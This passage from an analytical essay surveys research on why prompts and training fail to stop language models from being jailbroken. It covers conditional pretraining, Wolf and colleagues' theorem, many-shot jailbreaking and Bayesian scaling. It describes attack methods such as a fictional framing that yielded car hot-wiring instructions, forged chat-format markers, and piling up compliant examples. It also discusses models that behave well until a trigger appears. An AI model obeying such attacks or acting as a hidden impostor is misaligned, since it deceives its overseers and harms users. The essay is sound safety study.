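Opening a prompt by saying that everything in it is true does not establish its genre. Nardo explained why with a phrase from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, "there is no outside-text". In Nardo's reading, an outside-text is something like a preface or a blurb, which describes a story from outside it, so a false sentence there is a lie rather than fiction. The developer wants the opening line to work like a preface, but the model receives it as part of a single text. The film *Fargo* (1996) similarly opens with the claim that it is a true story, and that claim is part of the fiction.

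By Bayes' rule, an assurance of truth is evidence that a text is true only if true texts are more likely than fiction to contain it. Encyclopaedias do not usually include one. If one factual text in 10,000 opens with such an assurance and one story in 1,000 does, the assurance multiplies the odds that the text is fiction by ten. Adding a sentence to support the assurance would raise the same problem.

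One reader therefore suggested a reserved token, a symbol that occurs nowhere on the internet. The developers would put it before training texts they know to be true, and later before whatever they want the model to treat as true. If the token never preceded fiction, the formula would give fiction a weight of exactly zero after it, and nothing a user wrote could raise that weight.

The same reader saw why this might fail. A symbol that never occurs on the internet has no meaning until training gives it one, and developers can train it only on statements that people can check. The symbol could come to mean either "true" or "what a careful person would believe", since both fit all those examples. The two meanings can give different answers to a hard question, such as whether a proposed microscopic robot would kill everyone. Researchers call the general problem of getting a model to report what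 it has worked out, even where people cannot check the answer, "eliciting latent knowledge".

Others added that a few errors among the training examples would suggest a speaker who is usually truthful and sometimes sneaky. Even without errors, a token that guarantees truth is so unusual that the model might favour a more ordinary explanation of the pattern. The token might also stop working if the surrounding text looked like a story about manipulation, since fiction also has characters with thoughts planted in their heads.

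Nardo thought that if fine-tuning could make a model take some outside-text as literally true, it would solve a large part of the alignment problem. A reader thought the opposite, because text that overrides everything else could install any character, including a terrible one, whereas a model without it at least stays within human storytelling and its happy endings. This objection is mainly about who can write the overriding text, which is a safeguard if only the developer can write it but a perfect jailbreak if an attacker can.

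Chat models already have something similar. Reserved tokens mark where the user's and the assistant's turns begin, and a commenter reported that ChatGPT removes anything resembling them from what users type. Users therefore can't forge the assistant's turn, but one still got instructions for hot-wiring a car by using the story of Chad McCool. The tokens establish that the document is a chat transcript, but users can write a story within their own turn, so the genre of the text inside the transcript isn't fixed. Later attacks that change only the style of a forbidden request exploit a similar gap.

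One commenter argued that training is the true outside-text, because the signal that adjusts the network is not text and the model cannot read it as fiction. Enough training could make a model answer every prompt with "The cat sat on the mat". That model would meet the worst-case standard but would be useless. The commenter expected that, in general, the more firmly a rule is fixed outside the text, the less flexibly the model can reason with it.

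### An experiment with labelled training text

When a reader suggested cleaning the training data, another replied with a link to an experiment from the previous month. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small language models from scratch on text that software had scored for quality. Their favoured method, conditional training, puts a reserved token meaning "good" or "bad" in front of every sentence or line of code, which divides the training text into two artificial genres. The model learns to predict all of the text, including these tokens. To generate new text, the program gives the model the "good" token first.

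The team tested this on three kinds of unwanted output: toxic language, personal information such as names and phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's official style guide. They compared conditional training with ordinary training and with four other ways of using the scores.

| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Keeps it, with a "bad" label | Large improvement on all three tasks, at the lowest overall cost in ability |
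| Filtering | Drops the worst documents and repeats the rest | Also a large improvement, but the greatest loss of ability on two tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of each of its tokens | Large improvement on toxicity, small on the other two |
| Reward-weighted regression | Multiplies its influence by exp(score/β) | Slight improvement, marked loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same after subtracting the expected score | Slight improvement, marked loss of ability |

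The toxicity score is the probability, according to an automatic classifier, that a text is toxic. Over 4,096 samples generated without a prompt, it averaged 0.0141 for the ordinarily trained model and 0.0011 for the conditionally trained one, which is about 13 times lower. The score was still falling when training ended. The conditionally trained models did slightly better than the ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse on programming problems.

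Reward-weighted regression, which uses the same exponential factor as the formula for ideal RLHF, was among the least effective methods. Labelling text as good or bad worked much better here than giving the bad text less weight. This is weak evidence about RLHF itself, which scores the model's own output instead of a fixed set of documents, but it supports the claim that a model can learn from bad text without imitating it.

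Korbak and colleagues also had another language model, OpenAI's InstructGPT, write prompts intended to bring out the unwanted output. For ten rounds, they showed it examples chosen mostly from its successes so far. On toxicity and personal information, the conditionally trained models ended with scores for unwanted output up to ten times lower than those of ordinary models. But every model's scores rose from round to round, with no clear sign of levelling off. The team concluded that an attacker who can only send prompts can still exploit these models. Their result resembles the invented example above, in which fixing the genre makes bad behaviour rarer and harder to bring out, but not impossible.

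The researchers also compared labelling from the start with labelling late. They took ordinary models that had completed half or 90% of their training and used labels for the rest. On personal information, the final score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the last half, and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. The difference was larger under attack. The model with labels throughout took ten rounds to become as bad as a model with late labels was after one.

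In a LessWrong post about *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, the team proposed the "Fresh Start Hypothesis", that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, but acknowledged that they had no strong evidence for it. They had left RLHF, the method behind ChatGPT, out of the comparison because their attempts at it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show that labelling works better than well-run RLHF. They expected labelling to need more data than RLHF to produce a usable assistant, but thought it could reduce the amount of RLHF required.

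The models had 124 million parameters, about 1,400 times fewer than GPT-3. When a reader asked whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters, the team replied that it was not sure. The unwanted behaviour was also simple, since software can usually recognise an insult or a phone number from the sentence alone. A similar classifier would label an impostor's early answers "good", so the experiment gives no evidence about impostors.

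The labels also introduce a risk. In the discussion below *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, the team confirmed that the models tend to write toxic text when started with the "bad" token, even though the strict threshold labeled about 95% of sentences "bad", most of them presumably harmless. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can choose the token, so in this form the method fails the tamper standard without any retraining. A reader suggested deleting the "bad" token before release, which would force an attacker to rediscover it. The team thought one could also block the corresponding pattern in the network's internal activity, but they reported no test of either idea.

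### Dearnaley's case for labels

The most enthusiastic response came in November 2023, when Roger Dearnaley wrote in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* that the experiment had significantly lowered his estimate of the near-term risk of an AI catastrophe. He accepted the Waluigi effect as a weakness of prompts, but he expected behaviour learned throughout training to be stronger than anything in a prompt, and to last as long as the program enforced it.

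His version uses separate labels for deceit, power-seeking, crime and so on to mark where each such passage begins and ends. While the model generates text, the program sets the probability of a forbidden label to zero. The model then cannot write a villain's lie, because it would first have to generate the label for deceit.

This answers the problem of the impostor if the labels are right. Dearnaley argued that labelling is easier than catching a clever AI in a lie, because the classifier only has to recognise deceit by people who wrote in the past and were not trying to fool it. The classifier can also use the whole novel to label Bob's answers in the first chapter as lies, whereas a rater in RLHF sees only the answers.

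How well this works depends on the classifier. As a rough example, suppose that 2% of the sentences a model would write are lies, and that the classifier recognised 95% of the lies in the training text. Banning the label then leaves the unlabelled lies, which make up about 0.1% of what the model writes. That is a twentyfold improvement for ordinary use, but a determined user would look for prompts that lead to the kinds of lie the classifier missed.

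Dearnaley also proposed labels for genre, such as fiction, research, opinion and high-stakes text. Inventing details is creative in a story but dangerous in medical advice, and he thought explicit labels might help a model keep the two genres apart when a jailbreak blurs them. The label for anger could be allowed in a novel but banned in a customer-service chatbot. Developers could also record how likely the model was to produce a forbidden label just before the program blocked it, and treat a high value as a sign of an attempted jailbreak.

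He went further and claimed that under such a ban the model never simulates a bad character. His own warning signal makes this doubtful. If the probability of the deceit label rises during a jailbreak, the network is already representing a speaker who would lie next, and the ban only stops the lie from appearing under that label. A bad character could also keep writing sentences that are individually harmless.

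Dearnaley listed several limits. The method covers bad behaviour that the model learned from people or can recognise as similar, but probably not new kinds invented by a system far more intelligent than we are. Someone has to divide bad behaviour into a manageable number of categories. Changes are slow and expensive because they require new pretraining. He also expected it to be hard to protect the method against skilled jailbreaking, since nobody knows how to build a classifier of this kind that resists carefully chosen inputs. He was therefore optimistic that the method could greatly reduce risk, but did not claim that it met the worst-case standard.

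### Asking for text that looks helpful

Prompts and labels both select text by how it looks. A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* argued that conditioning on text that looks helpful mostly selects text that is helpful, but also makes harmful things that usually look harmless more likely. Once the prompt has removed everything openly bad, any remaining harm will be of a strange kind. The commenter was not very worried about waluigis, and thought it more dangerous that the model might predict the output of a deceptive AI that behaves well until it has a reason not to.

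*Conditioning Predictive Models* makes the related argument that getting more useful output from a predictive model requires conditioning on something less likely, and that each such step adds to "simulation risk", which includes the risk that the model predicts the output of a malign AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's odds that a text comes from such an AI rather than a human expert are 1 to 10 million. If the user requests an ordinary good answer that either would write equally often, the odds stay the same. If the user requests a solution that the expert would find once in a million attempts and the AI half the time, the odds rise 500,000-fold, to 1 to 20.

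This is a problem for the idea that a new genre of assistant transcripts will be free of villains. The genre is safest where the assistant's answers resemble those that competent people already write, because the model can attribute them to honest authors. No human could write a superhuman assistant's answers, so the model has to base its idea of the speaker on something else. *Conditioning Predictive Models* still argues that asking the model to predict a good outcome can do much better than merely hoping for one, as long as the model assigns a low probability to a malign superintelligence already existing.

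## April 2023: a theorem on what prompts can bring back

In April 2023, a month after Nardo's essay, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and AI21 Labs turned the mixture picture into a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They assumed that a model's distribution contains a bad part, which may be extremely rare but always behaves badly and remains distinguishable from the rest. They proved that some prompt then makes the whole model behave like the bad part. The length of this prompt grows only with the logarithm of the bad part's rarity, so if bad behaviour is a million times rarer, the prompt may need to be only a sentence or two longer. They presented the final version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

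### A score for behaviour and a measure of evidence

The theorem concerns one kind of behaviour at a time, such as politeness or honesty. A function B gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The model's behaviour after a prompt s is the average score of the next sentence it would write:

B_P(s) = average of B(x) over sentences x drawn from P(x | s)

A reliably polite assistant has an average close to +1 after ordinary prompts, and an attacker looks for a prompt that brings the average below zero.

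Wolf and colleagues split the model's distribution over whole texts in two:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is the bad part, P₊ is the good part, and α is the bad part's prior weight. The paper justifies this split on the grounds that the training text comes from many sources, which can be grouped into the badly behaved ones and the rest. The theorem also requires P₋'s average score to be at most γ, a fixed negative number, after every possible prompt.

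The remaining assumption concerns how much evidence a bad sentence provides. When the bad part writes a text, each new sentence has one probability under P₋ and another under P₊, given the text so far. P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊ if the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second is greater than β on average, however long the text already is. This average is a KL divergence, the measure that also appears in the RLHF formula, but β here is unrelated to the penalty weight there.

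With β = 10, a typical sentence from the bad part multiplies the odds on that part by at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In the earlier example, the swindler was 50 times as likely as the honest adviser to write such a line, which corresponds to a β of only 3.9.

### The theorem and its proof

Under these assumptions, for any ε greater than zero there is a prompt of

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

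sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε.

Suppose we sample n sentences from the bad part. The log-likelihood ratio of the whole text, comparing the bad part to the good part, is the sum of the log ratios for its sentences. Each sentence adds more than β on average, so the average for the whole text is greater than βn. At least one text must reach that average, so there is a prompt s that is more than e^(βn) times as likely under the bad part as under the good part.

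Before the prompt, the odds on the good part were (1 − α)/α. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the prompt are below e^(−βn)/α, which approaches zero as n increases.

The last step is to turn the odds into a score. Scores run from −1 to +1, so the averages of the two parts differ by at most 2, and the whole model's average differs from the bad part's by at most twice the good part's remaining weight. Choosing n so that the odds on the good part fall below ε/4 is more than enough, and solving for n gives the formula.

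If log 1/α = 20, the bad part has a weight of about two in a billion. With β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10, or 2.4 sentences. If every sentence adds exactly 10 to the log odds of the bad part, the odds against it start at 485 million to 1, fall to 22,000 to 1 after one sentence and are even after two. After three, they are 22,000 to 1 in its favour.

If further training makes the bad part another 485 million times rarer, so that log 1/α = 40, the bound on the length of the attacker's prompt rises by only two sentences, to 4.4.

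The theorem guarantees only that a suitable prompt exists, which matters for the worst-case standard but gives a developer little information about ordinary use. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues show that such prompts need not be rare among texts the bad part generates. They assume that the variance of the total evidence is below σ² per sentence. A prompt drawn from the bad part, with no search for the best one, then works with probability at least 1 − δ if it is longer than both twice the original bound and 4σ²/(β²δ) sentences. With β = 20, σ² = 50 and δ = 0.1, the second figure is five sentences.

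### Aligning prompts, conversations and repeated sampling

Developers often put their own instructions in front of the user's text. Suppose these instructions are m sentences of the kind the good part would write, and that each gives, on average, less than β′ of evidence for the good part. The attacker has to outweigh them, which adds

(β′/β) · m + (σ/β) · √(m/δ) + 1

sentences to the bound, with a probability of at least 1 − δ that the guarantee holds. The middle term allows for instructions that happen to be unusually strong evidence. With β = 20, β′ = 30, σ² = 50 and δ = 0.1, ten sentences of instructions add 15 + 3.5 + 1, or 19.5 sentences. Longer instructions thus protect better, but an attacker with enough room can always write more.

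This result does not cover the reserved token that a reader of Nardo's essay proposed. If the good part sometimes produces a symbol that the bad part never does, the average evidence for the good part is infinite and no finite β′ exists.

In a conversation, the model's own replies also count as evidence. If a user asks an assistant for a racist statement, it will probably refuse, and the refusal makes the good part more likely from then on. Suppose the user spreads the attack over ten turns, the assistant answers each with three sentences, and the constants are as above, with log 1/α = 20 and ε = 0.1. The bound is then about 117 sentences in all, compared with 1.2 for a single opening prompt.

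This is the opposite of the drift Nardo predicted, because a user who writes too little in each turn may never overcome the effect of the good replies. The figure of 117 sentences is an upper bound, so a cleverer user might need far fewer.

A developer can also have the model write n answers and show the user only the best one. If the scoring is perfect, the user sees a bad answer only when all n come from the bad part. The attacker must therefore push the good part's weight down to roughly 1/n of what was enough before, which adds (log n)/β sentences to the bound. With β = 10, choosing the best of a thousand answers adds 0.7 sentences and takes about a thousand times the computing. The result assumes that the procedure always returns an answer, so it does not apply to a program that can withhold all of them.

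### The experiment with Llama 2

No one knows how to extract the bad part of a real model, if it has one, so the team made a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, Meta's 2023 assistant, on statements that express an unwanted attitude. The statements came from a collection by Perez and colleagues, which has 500 good and 500 bad examples for each of more than 100 behaviours. The main experiments dealt with agreeableness and hostility to immigration.

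To estimate the constants, the team used the original chat model as the good part and compared the two models' probabilities for text written by the bad copy. For agreeableness, this gave the values used above, with β about 20, β′ about 30 and σ² about 50. For hostility to immigration, β was roughly half as large. Each comparison covered only the next eight tokens, so a β of 20 means that each token was, on average, about 12 times as likely under the bad copy as under the original model.

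The team then fed the chat model the bad copy's text one sentence at a time. After each sentence, they sampled 32 replies and judged by hand whether the first sentence of each was good or bad. They had estimated from the models' probabilities that the replies would turn bad after log(1/α)/β = 3 sentences, and the replies did so after about three. The default aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Some replies showed the bad attitude while others tried to avoid it, as one would expect from a mixture of two speakers.

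This agreement supports the theory, because the team estimated the turning point from probabilities and checked it against what the model wrote. But it does not show that the chat model contains a bad part. One can fit α and β by comparing the chat model with any fine-tuned copy, and a model that tends to continue in the manner of the preceding text would also come to resemble the copy. Across the team's experiments, log 1/α was between 18 and 30, which would mean a weight between 1 in 66 million and 1 in 11 trillion. Those figures describe the chat model only if the stand-in resembles something inside it.

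The format of the prompts also mattered. When the team estimated β, they separated the bad copy's statements with line breaks. The chat model stayed well behaved when given these prompts, which is why it could serve as the good part. In the later test, the team separated the statements with imitations of the markers that open and close a user's message in Llama 2's chat format, and the chat model turned bad. A mixture of one good and one bad speaker doesn't by itself explain why the same kind of content had different effects in the two formats, at least at the lengths the team tried. The difference fits better with the reply to Nardo that a model also tracks what kind of document it is given.

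### Whether training made the bad behaviour easier to reach

The team repeated the test on the base version of Llama 2 13B and estimated a β of 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's value. They suggested that RLHF might make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so perhaps easier to bring out with a prompt. This would be a mathematical form of the Waluigi effect, but they left it as a conjecture.

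Training changes both α and β, so a larger β does not necessarily shorten the prompt an attacker needs. The turning point is at log(1/α)/β, so if β grows fivefold, the prompt gets shorter only if log(1/α) grows less than fivefold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model has a bad part with a weight of 5% and a β of 1.5. The odds are then about even after two sentences. If training multiplies β by five but reduces the weight to one in six billion, the attacker needs three sentences.

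After a single sentence, the base model produced bad replies, while the chat model still produced only good ones. This is evidence against the conjecture for these two attitudes. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the team used line breaks for the base model and the imitation markers for the chat model. There is also little reason to expect good replies from a base model, and the team noted that its replies to such prompts were usually either bad or irrelevant.

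### The bad part has to be a persistent character

The abstract of *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* extends the result to "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model", but the theorem covers less. For example, a model that ignores its prompt and makes each sentence bad with probability 1% can always produce bad sentences, but no prompt can make them more common. The theorem does not apply here because no fixed-weight part of the model is bad all the time.

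One can still force a split by putting every text made up only of bad sentences into the bad part. For texts of 100 sentences, this part has weight α = 0.01¹⁰⁰, so log 1/α is about 460. Each bad sentence in the prompt contributes log 100, or about 4.6, so the attacker would have to write all 100 sentences and the model would have none left to write.

There are many ways to split a distribution, each with its own α and β. For the theorem to guarantee a short attack, at least one split must have a bad part whose weight does not shrink as texts get longer, which means the model must contain something like a character who is bad throughout. The proof assumes this persona picture, which Nardo and others proposed.

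Nardo's impostor does not meet the theorem's conditions, which describe a character who behaves badly in the open. Until his trigger appears, the impostor writes just what an honest character would, so his average score is positive and β is zero.

The theorem requires the bad part to behave badly after every prompt, but the proof uses this requirement only for the one prompt it constructs. It would therefore be enough for the bad part to stay bad after a long run of its own bad text. A bad part that behaves well until it is triggered might meet this weaker condition once triggered. The attacker would still have to find the trigger, and the formula doesn't estimate how hard that is.

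Models that can change speakers are another difficulty. If an honest character can replace a villain halfway through a text, the villain is no longer a part that is always bad. One of Nardo's readers proposed transcripts of recovering assistants, which would encourage such changes.

### The evidence has to keep coming

The formula also depends on each further bad sentence adding about as much evidence as the last. Wolf and colleagues show that the evidence from the nth sentence can instead shrink in proportion to 1/n^η, provided that η is less than 1, because the total still grows without limit. With η = ½, the total grows like the square root of the prompt's length, so doubling log 1/α roughly quadruples the required prompt length.

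If the evidence shrinks faster, the attack can fail no matter how long the prompt is. Suppose the first sentence contributes 10 and each later sentence contributes half as much as the one before. The total never reaches 20, so a bad part with log 1/α = 40 stays extremely unlikely.

This could happen because a well-behaved writer may quote bad text. A moderator's report that lists ten insults will probably list an eleventh, so the eleventh reveals little about the moderator. Likewise, a long hostile prompt would reveal little about an assistant's character if the assistant treats the user's text as something to read and not as a sample of its own writing. This may be why the chat model stayed well behaved when line breaks separated the bad statements, but the team did not test that explanation.

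### Exact mixtures and real models

A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each next token. If the split into P₋ and P₊ holds exactly for whole texts, Bayes' rule follows, whatever the network does internally. Critics of the persona picture sometimes object that a real model does not carry out exact Bayesian updating, but the doubtful assumption is that the split holds.

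An approximate split isn't enough when α is tiny. If a mixture matches a model's distribution only to within one part in a million, a component with a weight of two in a billion may not exist. The model could behave like the mixture on nearly every text and still respond differently to the rare texts an attacker would use.

Wolf and colleagues offer indirect evidence for the split. A simple classifier using the internal activity of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model could tell good statements from bad ones with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 behaviours. They argue that, under further conditions, such a separation can be translated into a good and a bad part of the output. But the high accuracy is weak evidence for a separate bad speaker, because a model has to distinguish insults from compliments to predict either, and a reliably polite assistant would also need to recognise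 an insult.

The theorem also applies only to a model whose weights stay fixed during the attack and whose answers go straight to the user. Retraining the model beforehand isn't enough alone to avoid the theorem, because it applies to the new weights if a bad part remains. In their conference slides, Wolf and colleagues suggest that methods that intervene while the model runs might remedy the weakness. One such method is activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the network's internal activity.

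The theorem also does not cover a separate program that filters the model's answers. An attacker would need a prompt that produces a bad answer that gets past the filter. Whether such a prompt exists depends on the filter as well as the model.

### What a length limit can guarantee

Wolf and colleagues point out that a better aligned model needs a longer misaligning prompt, so limiting prompt length could in theory protect against misalignment. But the formula gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest successful prompt, so it can't be used to show that a given limit is safe. If the bound is 4.4 sentences, a prompt of one sentence may still work.

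A guarantee requires a limit on how much evidence a sentence can provide. If no sentence can multiply the odds on the bad part by more than e^M, a prompt of L sentences can multiply them by at most e^(ML). To keep the bad part's weight below about one in a million, the developer must keep α at or below e^(−ML)/1,000,000. The table shows the result for M = 10, assuming 25 tokens per sentence.

| Longest prompt | Approximate largest safe α |
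|---|---|
| 3 sentences | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 100 sentences | 10⁻⁴⁴⁰ |
| 40,000 sentences (a million tokens) | 10⁻¹⁷⁴⁰⁰⁰ |

Limiting prompts to three sentences would rule out most uses of an assistant, and even then the bad part would have to be rarer than any the team estimated in Llama 2. For longer prompts, the required weights are far too small to check by sampling answers. In the idealised formula for RLHF, where α is the bad part's weight, log 1/α grows roughly in proportion to the reward gap divided by the penalty weight. With a reward gap of 10, reducing α to 10⁻⁴⁴⁰ would require a penalty weight of about 0.01, which leaves the base model with very little influence on the result.

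The length limit may not exist either. If there is a sentence that the bad part might write and the good part never would, including that one sentence in the prompt removes the good part completely. Even if the limit works as intended, the good part must behave well after every prompt within it.

### Later attempts at an impossibility theorem

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Mission Impossible* without relying on personas. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as how to bake a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. An attacker may change the query but must keep the concept, as people do when they set a dangerous request in an imaginary world without ethical rules. Each harmful concept has a set of harmful answers and a set of safe ones, including refusals. An attack succeeds if the total probability of the harmful answers is at least p. This threshold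 should be low, since an attacker can ask about 1/p times and expect to get a harmful answer.

They assume that training makes harmful answers less likely without eliminating any, and that the attacker can shift the model's distribution over answers by up to a distance ε. Some distributions are so safe that a shift of this size does not reach p. Among all conceivable distributions over the answers, these make up a share of about 1 − Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a increases with ε and the number of harmful answers. If trained models are at most c times as concentrated in this safe region as randomly chosen distributions would be, the attacker succeeds with probability at least

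1 − c · (1 − Φ(a))

The probability refers to the various models that training might have produced.

In a rough example with 10,001 possible answers, 50 of them harmful, p = 1% and ε = 0.05, about 55% of all distributions are out of the attacker's reach. The attacker succeeds at least 45% of the time if c = 1, but if c = 2 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

Safety training is meant to move a model into this region, so c could be very large. Su and colleagues call their theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but they note that it applies only if the trained models are not concentrated in an extremely safe area. The theorem implies that a random distribution is unlikely to be safe when there are many harmful answers, but it doesn't rule out good training finding a safe one. Wolf and colleagues also derive the attacker's power from the evidence in the prompt, whereas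 Su and colleagues assume it when they choose ε.

Su and colleagues used their analysis to modify RLHF. The usual penalty keeps the model's answer to a harmful request close to what the earlier, less safe model would say. Their version instead keeps it close to what the earlier model says when the same request comes with an instruction to follow ethical standards. They tested this change on eleven ways of making harmful requests, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a variant of RLHF that needs no separate reward model.

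| Method | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Successful attacks, AdvBench | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.3 |
| Ordinary DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% | 6.8 |
| DPO with the changed penalty | 37.0% | 20.9% | 6.6 |

HarmBench and AdvBench are collections of harmful requests. The change improved safety, though the model was slightly less helpful than one trained with ordinary DPO, and more than a third of the attacks on HarmBench still succeeded. When the team added the instruction to harmless requests as well, safety got worse. The improvement is only partial because, as with ordinary RLHF, the new model can still give any harmful answer that the earlier model can give after the instruction.

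A more recent theorem, from *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026), takes a different approach by treating a model's inputs as points in a continuous space. The model must follow one pattern of response in a harmful region of that space and a different one in a harmless region, but no single setting of its parameters can match both exactly. The proof assumes that the responses are analytic functions, whose values on any small region of a connected space determine their values everywhere in it. A model that exactly matches the first pattern in the harmful region must therefore follow it in the harmless region too. The argument does not rule out a model that matches both patterns very closely, so it sets no minimum rate of successful attacks.

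## 2023 to 2026: aligned models under hostile and long prompts

In April 2023, Wolf and colleagues published a theorem stating that enough hostile text will overcome any prior in favour of good behaviour, as long as further text keeps adding evidence. Most context windows then held about 4,000 tokens, so researchers had little room to test this. A year later, some models accepted a million tokens. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used this room to measure how a model's answers change as its prompt fills with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

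### How harmful answers grow with the number of examples

Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's 2023 model, but with 256 it consistently gave harmful answers. On requests about topics such as weapons and disinformation, the rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. In tests with yes/no questions about malign traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all give the unwanted answers.

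The growth followed a power law. If n is the number of examples,

average of −log P(harmful answer) = C · n^(−s) + K

A small value on the left means the harmful answer is likely. C sets where the curve starts, s is its slope on a graph with logarithmic scales, and K is the floor it approaches.

The table shows why the slope matters so much. It gives the number of examples needed to raise the probability of a harmful answer to 50%, using invented values of s and K = 0. The starting probability is the probability of a harmful answer after one example.

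| Slope s | Harmful answer starts at 1 in 22,000 | Harmful answer starts at 1 in 485 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 examples | 29 examples |
| 1/2 | 210 examples | 830 examples |
| 1/4 | 43,000 examples | 690,000 examples |

The behaviour in the right-hand column starts out 22,000 times rarer, yet the attacker needs only 2, 4 or 16 times as many examples. As in the theorem, the length of the prompt depends on the logarithm of the rarity. It is proportional to that logarithm in the theorem and in the first row, and to a higher power of it when the slope is shallower. If an example takes 250 tokens, a million-token window holds 4,000 examples, so the attacks in the last row would not fit.

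A floor K above zero would also help. If K were 5, the typical probability of a given harmful answer could never exceed e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. But K can be positive even for a model that always complies with harmful requests, because a long answer can be worded in many ways and each exact wording is unlikely.

The shape of the curve is harder to reconcile with the simplest mixture. With one good persona, one bad persona and steady evidence, −log P for the bad persona falls linearly until the odds are even and then shrinks exponentially. A power law instead falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Averaging over many questions could hide the difference, since a sum of exponential curves with different rates can look like a power law over a limited range. But Anil and colleagues also derived power laws without personas, from a simplified model of induction heads, which are parts of a network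 that find an earlier pattern and repeat what followed it. They did not test whether this mechanism operates in real models.

### The starting point and the slope

Anil and colleagues measured how the curve changed during both main kinds of alignment training, fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning. Both made harmful answers rarer at the start of the curve, but neither flattened its slope or significantly shifted its floor. With more of the same training, an attacker would therefore need a longer prompt, but the attack would still be possible.

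The team then trained models to give harmless replies to hostile prompts of this kind, containing up to ten examples. The slope again hardly changed. After enough fine-tuning, examples of good behaviour no longer made good answers more likely, but examples of bad behaviour still made bad answers more likely.

This is roughly what one would expect if training lowers the prior weight of bad behaviour but does not change how much evidence each example provides. Wolf and colleagues had conjectured that RLHF might also make bad behaviour more distinct, which would steepen the curve. Anil and colleagues report only that general alignment training did not reduce the slope, which does not settle the conjecture.

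The layout of the examples also shifted the starting point substantially but changed the slope very little. This bears on the argument about genre because a developer might hope to use a fixed transcript format to establish what kind of document the model is continuing.

The same kind of curve appeared in tests unrelated to harm, such as general-knowledge and common-sense questions. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also tended to learn faster from examples, so it took fewer examples to make them misbehave. Anil and colleagues concluded that removing the weakness may be difficult without damaging the ability to learn from examples, which is a large part of what makes these models useful.

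### Testing the Bayesian account directly

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted the mixture formula to models' behaviour, adding a parameter for how efficiently the model learns from examples.

They first trained small networks on artificial text drawn equally from five random sources, and the fitted prior weights were roughly equal, matching those shares. They then fine-tuned the networks on only one source. A little fine-tuning changed the prior weights strongly but left the networks' knowledge of the other sources intact. More fine-tuning damaged that knowledge too, and larger networks needed more of it before examples in the prompt stopped bringing the other sources back. So fine-tuning can do more than reweight the sources, at least in a toy network trained for long enough.

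Arora and colleagues examined one real model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after such training and found only reweighting. Unsafe behaviour had a lower prior weight in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version, but with enough examples it took over in both. They suggest that companies may use too little computing power at this stage, compared with the original training, to change what the model has learned.

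Their Bayesian formula did not clearly outperform the alternatives. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula did best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but the team ran that test on the artificial data. They concluded that real models behave in a way compatible with Bayesian updating, but did not claim to have proved that the models work this way.

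Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the case in which each further example adds less evidence than the last. After N examples of a persona, their formula for the log odds on that persona is

b + γN^(1−η) + a·m

Here b is the starting log odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and η is the rate at which evidence shrinks. The last term is the effect of activation steering with a vector of strength m. The team fitted these constants to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to yes/no questions, using five personas that included a psychopath and a moral nihilist. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted well how many examples would make the persona more likely than not.

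Wolf and colleagues had suggested steering as a possible remedy for the weakness they described. In this formula, steering changes only the starting odds. With b = −6, γ = 1 and η = ½, the persona reaches even odds after 36 examples. Steering against it by 2 units of log odds delays this to 64 examples, and no fixed amount of steering delays it forever. The formula does not cover very strong steering, because that pushes the network's activity into regions where the relationship no longer holds.

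Bigelow and colleagues tested only models of 7 billion to 9 billion parameters in this way, and their formula describes average behaviour better than individual answers. The questions also make it hard to tell whether a model has changed character or learned a rule, because it can answer like a psychopath just by learning that the expected answer is always the psychopath's. The team found similar curves when the model learned scrambled labels for financial news, a task that involves no persona. The results are good evidence that the effect of examples accumulates much as Bayes' rule suggests, but weaker evidence that the model is weighing different characters.

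### Harmful requests in verse and in stories

A prompt full of bad answers is evidence that the assistant is bad, but a poem is not obviously evidence of that. If post-training had selected a character who cares about harm, that character should refuse a dangerous request in verse as readily as in prose.

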